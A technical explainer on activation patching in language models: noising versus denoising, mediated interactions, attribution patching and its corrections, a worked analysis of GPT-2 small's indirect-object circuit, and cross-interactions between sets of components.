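| Subject–verb agreement | One word is singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect-object identification | The two names change places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A profession becomes "man" or "woman" | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect-object identification | Three new names, none repeated (ABC) | 0.509 |

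The correlations on the last two tasks were lower still in larger models, with minimums of 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL and 0.15 for indirect-object identification with ABC prompts in GPT-2 medium. Agreement doesn't decline steadily with size, since the second minimum came from the medium model rather than the XL one. The comparison also included Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, but it left out Greater-Than for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 because they don't produce a two-digit year ending as a single token.

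Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to prompt similarity, since similar prompts make both d and b small. The two rows for indirect-object identification are the best evidence for this, because they differ only in the corrupted prompt. The other tasks also differ in what the model has to compute, which may change the curvature.

The same explanation fits an older result from Vig and colleagues, who found that the two indirect effects of attention heads were almost equal on the Winobias sentences. Their prompts differed by a single pronoun, and they assumed no interaction in their framework. That assumption was reasonable for those prompts, but it doesn't carry over to the same models on other tasks.

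Similar prompts can make the rankings agree, but they also test less of the task. Exchanging the names leaves one name repeated in both prompts, so a component that only detects repetition does much the same thing on each. Several heads that rank highly with ABC prompts drop out of both rankings when the names change places. A correlation near 1 means that the choice between noising and denoising hardly affects the order, but the rankings can still leave out components that the task requires.

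### Compiled models have almost no interaction

Researchers test circuit-finding methods on models whose circuits they already know. Some of these models come from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in 129 Tracr programs from the repository of InterpBench, an interpretability benchmark. In 99 of them (77%), the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and prompt pair. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

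Tracr gives each program variable its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can therefore produce an interaction only if a later operation combines the component's output with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts. Otherwise the two changes affect the model's output separately, and the third condition for zero interaction holds.

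On the 99 programs, noising and denoising a single component give the same result, so a benchmark built from them can't show whether a method works with one effect but fails with the other. It also can't penalise a method for treating a component's contribution as fixed, because in these programs the contribution doesn't depend on the bypass. Such benchmarks are still useful for finding programming errors and checking that a method can recover a known structure. But a high score is weak evidence that a method will rank components correctly in a trained language model, where the noising and denoising rankings may have a correlation of 0.5 or less.

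### The outcome scale

As the earlier example with a ratio of probabilities showed, the size of an interaction depends on the scale of the output metric. Its sign can change too. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, illustrate this with data on lung cancer:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-smoker** | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| **Smoker** | 0.95% | 4.50% |

Asbestos raises the risk of lung cancer by 0.56 percentage points for non-smokers and by 3.55 points for smokers, so the interaction is positive on the difference scale. But it multiplies the risk by 6.1 for non-smokers and by only 4.7 for smokers, so the interaction is negative on the ratio scale. If both exposures have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is not very interesting, and that the purpose of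 the study should determine the scale. The difference in risk is the right measure for deciding whose homes to clear of asbestos first, because it shows where removal would prevent the most cases.

The same happens with the outputs of a language model. Suppose that only two next tokens are possible, and that the logit difference between the right and wrong one is −3 on the corrupted prompt. Changing the component adds 2 and changing the bypass adds 2, with no interaction. The four runs then give different results on other scales:

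| Output metric | Corrupted | Denoising | Noising | Clean | Pure indirect | Total indirect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of the right token | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Ratio of the two probabilities | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 2.72 | 0.32 | 2.35 | 2.03 |
| Log probability of the right token | −3.05 | −1.31 | −1.31 | −0.31 | 1.74 | 1.00 | −0.74 |

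The interaction is zero, positive or negative depending on the metric, and it also depends on the starting point. If the corrupted logit difference were −1 instead of −3, the interaction in probability would be −0.24, because the correct token would already be likely before the second change.

The logit difference is useful for studying what happens inside the model because it is a linear function of the final residual stream, apart from the last normalisation. An interaction on this scale therefore doesn't come from the softmax that produces the probabilities. Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, gives an example of how log probabilities can mislead. If the logit of "Rome" falls from 100 to 0, all other cities become much more probable, even though their logits stay at 0. However, *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that the logit difference depends on which wrong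 token the researcher chooses, and that this choice may be arbitrary when several continuations are plausible.

An interaction that reverses the direction of a component's effect doesn't depend on the scale in this way. If a component raises the output on the corrupted prompt and lowers it on the clean one, it does so on every scale that preserves the order of the outputs. This holds for a single prompt pair but not necessarily for averages over pairs, since a new scale can give some pairs more weight than others.

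### Attribution patching starts from one run

Exact patching in both directions is practical for the heads of GPT-2 small but not for individual neurons in a large model. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla.

Nanda's attribution patching estimates the effects of all components at once. It needs the two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the output metric with respect to every activation. The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as an activation starts to change. Multiplying it by the component's full change d gives a linear estimate of the effect.

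The gradient comes from one particular run, and this determines which indirect effect the method estimates. Nanda takes it from the corrupted run, which approximates denoising:

pure indirect effect ≈ d · (gradient on a′)

Kramár and colleagues take it from the clean run, which approximates noising:

total indirect effect ≈ d · (gradient on a)

Their formula has the opposite sign because they subtract the clean output from the patched one. Nanda notes that the method works in either direction. Two studies that report "attribution patching scores" may therefore be estimating different quantities, and the difference between those quantities includes the interaction.

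In the invented model Y = r + 2m + 3rm, the gradient with respect to m is 2 + 3r, which is 2 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run. Both estimates are exact only because Y is linear in m when r is fixed. Their difference is the interaction, 3.

### Two kinds of curvature

Suppose the output also has a term in m alone:

Y = r + 2m + 3rm + 2m²

The corrupted, denoising, noising and clean runs now give 0, 4, 1 and 8. The gradient is 2 + 3r + 4m, which is 2 in the corrupted run and 9 in the clean run.

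| Quantity | Exact value | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pure indirect effect | 4 | 2 |
| Total indirect effect | 7 | 9 |
| Total minus pure | 3 | 7 |

The interaction is still 3, because the new term doesn't involve r. But the gradient underestimates the pure effect by 2 and overestimates the total effect by 2, so the gap between the two estimates is 4 too large. Without the product term 3rm, there would be no interaction, but the gradients would still give an interaction of 4.

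The new error comes from curvature along the component's own change. If the Hessian H is roughly constant, then

pure indirect effect ≈ d · (gradient on a′) + ½ dᵀHd

total indirect effect ≈ d · (gradient on a) − ½ dᵀHd

interaction ≈ dᵀHb

The error term contains d twice, whereas the interaction contains d and b. Either can be large when the other is zero, so the size of the error in attribution patching is not evidence of whether a component interacts with the rest of the model. The difference between two uncorrected gradient estimates contains both terms, so it should not be reported as the interaction.

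Nanda tested the approximation on GPT-2 small with the names task. It worked well for the outputs of attention heads and for most layers, but badly for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP. A linear approximation suits small changes, and because the model rescales the stream, a change must be small relative to the rest of the stream. Replacing the entire stream is about as large a change as possible.

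### Cancelling paths and AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues studied when attribution patching misses important components and proposed a modified version called AtP\*. They worried more about missed components than about false alarms, because a researcher can check the highest-ranked components by exact patching but won't check those that seem unimportant.

One cause of misses is saturated attention. When a head gives almost all of its attention to one token, small changes to its queries or keys have hardly any effect, so the gradient is close to zero. The full change from one prompt to the other may still move the attention elsewhere. AtP\* therefore recomputes the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and uses the gradient only for later steps.

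The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the logits and its indirect effect through later layers. The component is the treatment here, so these are not the prompt's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component adds 10 to the output directly and later layers subtract 9, leaving a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates that subtraction by 10%, the estimated effect is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

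To counter this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It adds the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose a model has 24 layers and the whole subtraction of 9.9 passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.1. The combined score is (10 + 0 + 2.2) / 23, or about 0.53. A score this large makes the component less likely to be missed, although it is not an accurate estimate of the true effect.

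Kramár and colleagues looked for such cancellation in three neurons of Pythia-12B that the original method had missed most badly and this step recovered. Two fit the explanation, with ratios of direct to total effect of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation was the cause, it must have been between indirect paths. The problem also tended to be specific to a prompt pair, and the extra backward passes helped less when the researchers averaged over many pairs.

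AtP\* scores can't be used to calculate an interaction, because taking absolute values removes the sign. The method is designed to list components to check, and Kramár and colleagues evaluated how well it ranked them rather than how closely it matched the sizes of their effects. Their ranking is also for noising, so a component with a large pure effect and a small total one could be missing from the list even if the ranking were perfect. A study of interactions therefore needs a second list based on the corrupted run.

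### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the size of the estimate by adding the missing term ½ dᵀHd. A second backward pass gives the product Hd without computing the full Hessian H, which would be far too large. On Pythia-410M, the correction increased the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

They found that the relevant curvature comes mainly from how later parts of the network respond to the change, not from the patched neuron's activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

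The correction assumes that the curvature stays about the same over the whole change, and it can overshoot when the curvature varies. Zhang and Wang therefore also tested a version that divides the change into smaller steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at each. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

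| Model and task | Gradient alone | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The five-step version works very well on the names task in two of the three models, but it leaves most of the error on factual completion, where the corrupted prompt contains a random token. The results look better across all heads than for the most important ones. The one-step correction reduced the error by 72% to 90% for typical heads, but most of these heads have small effects that matter little for finding a circuit.

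Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction relative to the original estimate as a warning sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had such errors. The ratio is useful for deciding which components to measure exactly, but not for discarding results.

In Zhang and Wang's comparison on Pythia-410M, the average error for attention heads was 4.4% with ordinary attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with the second-order correction. The AtP\* figure may not represent the method fairly. Zhang and Wang wrote their own version because there was no official code, and they describe its second component as suppressing gradients where an activation changes region, whereas the original blocks one layer at a time to prevent cancellation. AtP\* was also designed to avoid overlooking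 components, not to minimise the error in their estimated effects.

These errors most likely apply to the total indirect effect, but Zhang and Wang's paper is not entirely clear on this. Its introduction describes a gradient at the corrupted activation, while its notation and experimental details start from the clean one. The correction works in both directions. In the example with the 2m² term, it changes the pure estimate from 2 to 4 and the total estimate from 9 to 7, and the difference between the corrected estimates is the correct interaction of 3. This is exact only because the example is quadratic. In a real model, the remaining errors in both estimates would affect the difference, which may be small compared with either effect.

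### Combining gradients with exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, don't need second derivatives. They patch some components exactly and use the errors in those components' estimates to correct the estimates for the rest. They take the gradient from the clean run, so they are again estimating the total indirect effect.

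The method relies on two regularities in the errors. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so the median error in a small sample can correct the estimates for all the others. With 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Each component also tends to have a similar error across prompts for the same task. Corrections learned from a few prompts reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%, without any exact measurements on the new prompts.

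The second regularity biases gradient-based estimates of an average interaction. Because a component's errors recur across prompts, they don't average out as random errors would. A larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, and the formula for the interval doesn't account for the bias. Patching a few dozen pairs exactly in both directions would show how large the bias is for each component under study.

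## Worked case, the heads that identify the indirect object

GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect-object identification is a good case for studying what an interaction means, because researchers already know what most of its heads do. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the circuit as a benchmark, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider it the closest thing to a ground truth in a realistic language model.

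### The task and the circuit

In the earlier example sentence, where Mary and John go to the store and John gives someone a drink, the name "John" appears twice and the indirect object, "Mary", appears once. A model can complete the sentence in three steps, by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that perform most of this computation, and sorted them into seven groups.

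| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first one, which gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the last word, pass on this signal so that the name movers attend less to "John" |
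| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to a name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At the last word, attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Affect the output mainly after an experimenter ablates the name movers |

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits with path patching. Three heads, the name movers, raised the logit difference most through their direct connection to the output. These heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name and copied whichever name they attended to. Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that influenced the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching those connections made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The same method led from the S-inhibition heads to the earlier groups.

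The backup group consists of eight heads from outside the other groups that had a direct effect above a 2% threshold once the name movers were removed. Only four of them behave like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of the token it attends to.

### Pure and total effects of single heads

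Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the pure and total indirect effects of all 144 heads on 1,000 prompt pairs. Each corrupted prompt keeps the wording of the clean one but uses three new names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". This removes the repetition as well as the names "Mary" and "John". The outcome in all four runs is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

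The table shows one head from each group. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, with layers and heads numbered from 0. The ranks run from the most positive effect to the most negative, and no 95% confidence interval is wider than ±0.073.

| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect | Mediated interaction | Total indirect effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
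| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |

Inserting L9H9's clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than inserting any other head's. Replacing the same output in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The head's clean output promotes "Mary" in both cases, but later heads respond differently.

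McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain one of these responses in *Copy Suppression*. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, L10H7 attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. In the clean run, L9H9 predicts "Mary", so L10H7 partly suppresses "Mary". Patching L9H9 removes both the prediction and the suppression it triggers. Backup heads, by contrast, attend more to a name when the name movers don't predict it. In both cases, later heads offset part of the patch's effect.

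Neither response is possible in the corrupted run, because the text does not contain "Mary" for these heads to attend to. Little then counteracts L9H9's contribution to the output. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but the results for the last layer fit it. Only one MLP and the final normalisation come after the heads in that layer, so almost nothing can respond to a patch. The circuit's three heads there, L11H2, L11H9 and L11H10, have interactions of 0.002, 0.015 and 0.021, although both indirect effects of L11H10 are about −0.8.

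L10H10 shows the same pattern as L9H9 on a smaller scale. Ablating the name movers barely changes L10H10's effect, so it must interact mainly with something else rather than being redundant with them.

L8H6 has the opposite pattern. It is an S-inhibition head, which changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". Replacing its output in the clean run makes them attend more to "John" and reduces the difference between "Mary" and "John" by 1.214, the largest total indirect effect of any head. In the corrupted run, the inserted output can still change where the name movers attend, but the only names available are Anna, Tom and Peter, and copying any of them hardly changes the difference between "Mary" and "John".

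The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads supply the signal that L8H6 passes on, and their pure effects are also close to zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this by the lack of a repeated name in the corrupted prompt, which means there is no duplicate to detect. This can't be the whole explanation, because denoising inserts a head's output from the clean prompt, where the head has already detected the repetition. The corrupted run also lacks the two names that later heads would have to select between.

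A different corrupted prompt could distinguish between the two explanations. One corruption that Heimersheim and Nanda list keeps both original names in the first clause but gives the second clause a new subject, such as Alice. If the missing names hide L8H6's effect, L8H6 should have a clear positive pure effect with this prompt, since the name movers could then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

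The interaction might also arise after the name movers, if later layers responded differently to the same name-mover output. Kadu and colleagues found little sign of this when they measured a name mover's effect with its output fixed, before and after changing an S-inhibition head. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of their size criteria in all eight sentence templates, but they treat the result as exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The result suggests that S-inhibition heads matter because they change what the name movers output, and that the same output has much the same effect whether or not an S-inhibition head is changed.

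L10H7 lowers the logit difference in both directions of patching. Patching its clean output into the corrupted run lowers the difference by 1.614, but removing that output from the clean run raises it by only 1.249. The other negative head, L11H10, probably accounts for some of the gap. McDougall and colleagues found that L11H10 often does the suppressing when L10H7 is missing, because a word that L10H7 has already suppressed no longer triggers further suppression.

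Vaidyanathan and colleagues call such heads harmful mechanisms, but they are harmful only on this task. On ordinary web text, L10H7 improves the model's predictions by stopping it from repeating words too readily. For example, suppressing "love" after "All's fair in love and" makes "war" more likely.

### What each ranking misses

Suppose a researcher knew that the circuit had 26 heads, but not which ones, and picked the 26 highest-ranked heads. The researcher would find 19 of the circuit's heads using the ranking by total indirect effect and 14 using the ranking by pure indirect effect.

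Heads that write a name to the output rank lower by total effect, which noising measures, than by pure effect. L9H9 falls from rank 1 to rank 12, and L9H6, another name mover, falls from rank 2 to rank 142. L9H6 has a pure effect of 1.085 but a total effect of −0.473, so replacing it in the clean run improves the model's answer. Someone with only the noising results would conclude that the head is harmful. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank 4, 5, 6 and 12 by pure effect, but 20, 15, 21 and 128 by total effect.

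Denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repetition. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads all rank between 2nd and 26th by total effect. By pure effect, only L5H5 remains in the top 26, and the other eight rank between 32nd and 139th.

The two lists complement each other, since 23 of the circuit's 26 heads are in the top 26 of at least one. The other three, L10H7, L11H10 and the backup head L11H2, have negative effects and are among the last four on both lists. Ranking by absolute size would put L10H7 first of all 144 heads for total effect and second for pure effect.

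Ranks exaggerate some of these differences. L5H5 is 19th by pure effect with a value of 0.020, and L8H6 is 133rd with −0.021, so 115 heads lie within about 0.04 of each other. L8H6's rank therefore matters less than the gap between its effects, which are 1.214 in one direction and almost zero in the other.

The score of 19 against 14 doesn't show that noising is more accurate either, because Wang and colleagues also used noising. They ran the model on the clean prompt and inserted activations from prompts with three new names. Their circuit partly reflects that choice, and a circuit traced by denoising might match the pure ranking better.

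### Exchanging the two names

The two rankings agree much better when the corrupted prompt exchanges Mary and John (rank correlation 0.919) than when it replaces all the names (0.509). With the exchange, the average interactions are also much smaller, but all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by total effect, including L5H5, which ranks second when all the names are replaced.

Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests why the induction heads disappear. S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where that name stands in the sentence. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences:

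| Signals in the replaced outputs | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Both original | 3.55 |
| Name reversed, position original | 1.77 |
| Name original, position reversed | −0.99 |
| Both reversed | −3.16 |

The position signal matters more, and it comes mainly from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching those heads with outputs from a sentence that repeated a different name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

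Swapping Mary and John throughout the sentence gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The repeated name still comes second in the first clause, so the position signal is the same as before. An induction head then has nearly the same output on both prompts, so patching it between these two prompts changes little, even though the model uses the head.

The collapse of the average interaction has a different cause, at least in part. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute it to the similarity of the prompts, but symmetry alone could produce it. When names are drawn at random, "Mary" is the right answer and "John" the wrong one as often as the reverse. For every pair of prompts there is then an equally likely mirror image, in which the clean and corrupted prompts have changed roles and the metric has changed sign. Let Y be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John",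 and let a be the prompt for which "Mary" is right. The pure indirect effect for this pair is

Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

In the mirror-image pair, a′ is the clean prompt and the metric is −Y, so the total indirect effect is

−Y(a′) − [−Y(a′, M(a))] = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The pure and total effects must be equal when averaged over all pairs and their mirror images, and the average interaction must be zero, however strongly the head interacts within each pair. A finite sample with randomly drawn names should come close to this. An average near zero is therefore weak evidence that the heads act independently when the names are swapped.

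A researcher who explored this task only by exchanging the names would have overlooked the induction heads. This also complicates the standard advice from Heimersheim and Nanda, who recommend small differences between prompts for exploratory patching and larger ones for confirming that a circuit is complete.

### Removing the interaction or reporting it

Interactions make single-head scores hard to interpret, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that looking for a score without interactions would be a mistake. Switching to the pure effect only changes which heads go undetected. Full control would require testing combinations of components, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

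They also argue that the interaction is informative in itself. Together with the pure effect, it separates three kinds of head in this circuit:

| Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Typical heads |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Name movers and the backups that resemble them |
| Near zero | Positive | Duplicate-token, induction, previous-token and S-inhibition heads |
| Negative | Positive | Negative name movers |

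Here they follow Ikram and VanderWeele, who describe diseases in which a risk factor causes damage that heals once the risk factor is gone. Acid reflux, for example, inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, inflammation without continuing reflux does not cause cancer, so the pure indirect effect is zero and the whole effect is mediated interaction. When the damage is irreversible, such as infertility after high exposure to radiation, the effect is purely indirect. Removing the cause after the damage has begun helps only in the first case. L8H6 resembles the inflammation because its output matters only while the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt.

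Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, take a less favourable view of interactions, although the two papers share a first author. They describe noising scores for individual heads as "systematically distorted" and illustrate the problem with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it anyway. Suzy's throw therefore makes no difference in a simple comparison, but it does if one holds fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle.

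The corresponding experiment patches a component M in the clean run while holding some later components W at their clean values, so that they can't compensate:

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

Researchers rarely know which components would compensate, so the method averages over many random choices of M and W. On the names task, ordinary noising gave the name movers a score of 0.14 and the backup name movers 0.74. With later heads held fixed, the name movers scored higher than the backups, as one would expect from their roles, at 1.16 compared with 0.60.

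However, holding later heads fixed can block the transmission of a head's effect as well as compensation for it. L8H6 influences the answer largely through the name movers, so most of its effect disappears if W contains all three. Averaging over random choices of W avoids losing the effect entirely, but the score then depends on how often the sampling fixes the name movers, and it no longer predicts the result of ablating the head and letting the rest of the model respond. The benefit of holding heads fixed also varies between models, and *Slaying the Hydra* reports the largest one on Qwen3.

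There are also reasons not to treat an interaction as a discovery about a head. L5H5 and L10H7 both have positive interactions but do entirely different things. A single number doesn't identify which components a head interacts with, and the average interaction can vanish when the corrupted prompt changes. The interactions also match the known groups imperfectly. Of the eight backup heads, five have negative interactions, two have interactions close to zero, and L9H7 has a clearly positive interaction of 0.181.

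On balance, reporting both the pure effect and the interaction is the better default. It takes one more patched run per head and prompt pair, and it loses no information because the two numbers add up to the ordinary noising result. Scores with later heads held fixed have a narrower use in finding heads whose contribution would otherwise be masked by compensation.

### Limits of the case

The functional interpretations depend on prior knowledge of the circuit. Wang and colleagues had already grouped the heads using path patching and attention patterns, and had found the backup heads by ablating all the name movers at once. So Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check whether the interactions matched these groups. In an unfamiliar circuit, a pure effect of zero and an interaction of 1 would show that a head depends on the rest of the network, but not what the head does. The groups in this circuit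 are also unusually distinct. Where a function is spread over many components, the interactions may not correspond to clear roles.

Averages also hide large variation between prompts. Only four circuit heads have a pure effect whose mean is larger than its standard deviation: L9H9, L9H6, L10H7 and L11H10, which are all name movers or negative name movers. Even for L9H9, the total effect is inconsistent. Its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.6, twice the mean of 0.294. If the effects were normally distributed, replacing L9H9 in the clean run would raise the logit difference on about three pairs in ten.

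Estimates of how well GPT-2 small performs the task also vary. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, counting a prompt as correct if the right name only has a higher logit than the wrong one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. Anyone reusing the circuit should therefore check whether the model succeeds on their own prompts.

All these measurements come from one small model and one task, and the heads' roles may not carry over even to a closely related model. In a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly influenced the logits, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names.

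## Sets of components whose effects do not add up

Researchers usually patch components one at a time but draw conclusions about groups of them, for example when they keep the highest-ranked heads and call the result a circuit. This is safe only if patching several components together has about the same effect as adding up their separate effects. For two components A and B, the difference is the cross-interaction:

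cross-interaction = joint effect − effect of A − effect of B

The mediated interaction describes how one component's effect depends on everything else the prompt changes. The cross-interaction is between two particular components, and patching one component at a time can't reveal it.

### Overlap in a linear chain

Suppose A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, B copies A, and the output copies B. Noising A lowers the output from 1 to 0, because B copies the corrupted value. Noising B alone does the same, and so does noising both. The separate effects add up to 2 and the joint effect is 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. The model is linear, but the sum is larger than the joint effect because both single effects include the same path.

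In any linear model where A comes before B, the cross-interaction is the part of A's effect that passes through B, with its sign reversed, so it can be positive. For example, suppose A directly adds 3 to the output and causes B to subtract 2. The effect of A is 1, the effect of B is −2 and the joint effect is 1, so the cross-interaction is +2.

Epidemiologists face the same problem in Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited genetic variants as natural experiments. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* reports simulations with three mediators. When no mediator caused another, the sum of the separately estimated indirect effects matched the result of analysing all three together. When the second mediator caused the third, the sum counted part of the effect twice.

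The table compares the chain with two nonlinear cases, the OR and AND circuits from earlier.

| Arrangement | Noising A | Noising B | Noising both | Cross-interaction, noising | Cross-interaction, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear chain | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Redundant: A or B is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Together only: the output needs A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Noising gives identical results for a chain of two components and for an AND circuit, in which two components work only together. Denoising distinguishes them, because restoring either component alone restores the output in the chain but not in the AND circuit. The cross-interaction changes sign with the direction of patching when it comes from a nonlinear combination of two parallel components, and keeps its sign when it comes from overlap in a linear chain. Real components often do some of both, so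 measuring both directions can suggest the source of the interaction but not establish it.

### Interactions of every order

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint noising effect of any set of components is the sum of

- the single effect of each component, and
- one cross-interaction for every subset with two or more members.

Let Y(R) be the output after noising every component in the set R, so that Y(∅) is the clean output. The cross-interaction of a subset T is

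xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R)

where the sum runs over all subsets R of T, including the empty set and T itself. For a pair, this is

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

The pair's cross-interaction also equals B's effect when A is already ablated minus B's effect when A is intact, which is often a more useful way to read it. Swapping A and B gives the same value.

The proof sums the formula over all subsets and collects the terms for each output Y(R). If R leaves out k members of the full set, the signs of Y(R) sum to (1 − 1)^k, which is zero for every k above 0. Only the output with everything noised and the clean output remain, and their difference is the joint effect.

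A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 cross-interactions, one for each subset of two or more components. Ten heads have 1,013, and the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have 67,108,837, of which 325 are between pairs. Each component's individual effect also splits into a pure indirect effect and a mediated interaction, so the joint effect contains both cross-interactions and mediated interactions.

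The decomposition is an algebraic identity that holds for any list of outputs, so its terms need not correspond to mechanisms. In a linear chain of three components, the single effects add up to 3, each of the three pairs has a cross-interaction of −1, and the triple has a cross-interaction of +1. The +1 corrects for the pair terms subtracting the overlap once too often, and doesn't indicate that the three components cooperate in some special way.

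### Knocking out the indirect-object circuit

The theorem also applies to groups of components, which leaves far fewer terms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided the 144 heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 in the indirect-object circuit and the 118 outside it. They noised each group at every token position, using the same 1,000 prompt pairs as for single heads.

| Heads noised | Fall in the logit difference |
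|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 ± 0.14 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 ± 0.08 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 ± 0.15 |

Ablating every head therefore does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The cross-interaction of the two groups is −2.52. The other heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact but reduce it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

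The other heads thus push towards the right name in one case and the wrong name in the other. GPT-2 small's ordinary logit difference on this task is about 3.56. If it is similar on these prompts, removing the circuit gives "John" the higher logit, while removing all the heads makes the two names' logits almost equal. The second result is expected when no head carries information about the original names.

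These numbers also show what a faithfulness score measures. Faithfulness is the usual test of a circuit, and it asks how well the model performs when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Written as a difference, it is the joint noising effect of the outside heads, here 1.44, and a perfect circuit would score 0. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, use the common normalised form:

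faithfulness = (circuit only − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Counting only heads, the circuit scores (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68, or 61%. The 118 heads outside the circuit score (3.68 − 4.75) / 3.68, or −29%, on their own. The two shares don't add up to 100% because of the cross-interaction.

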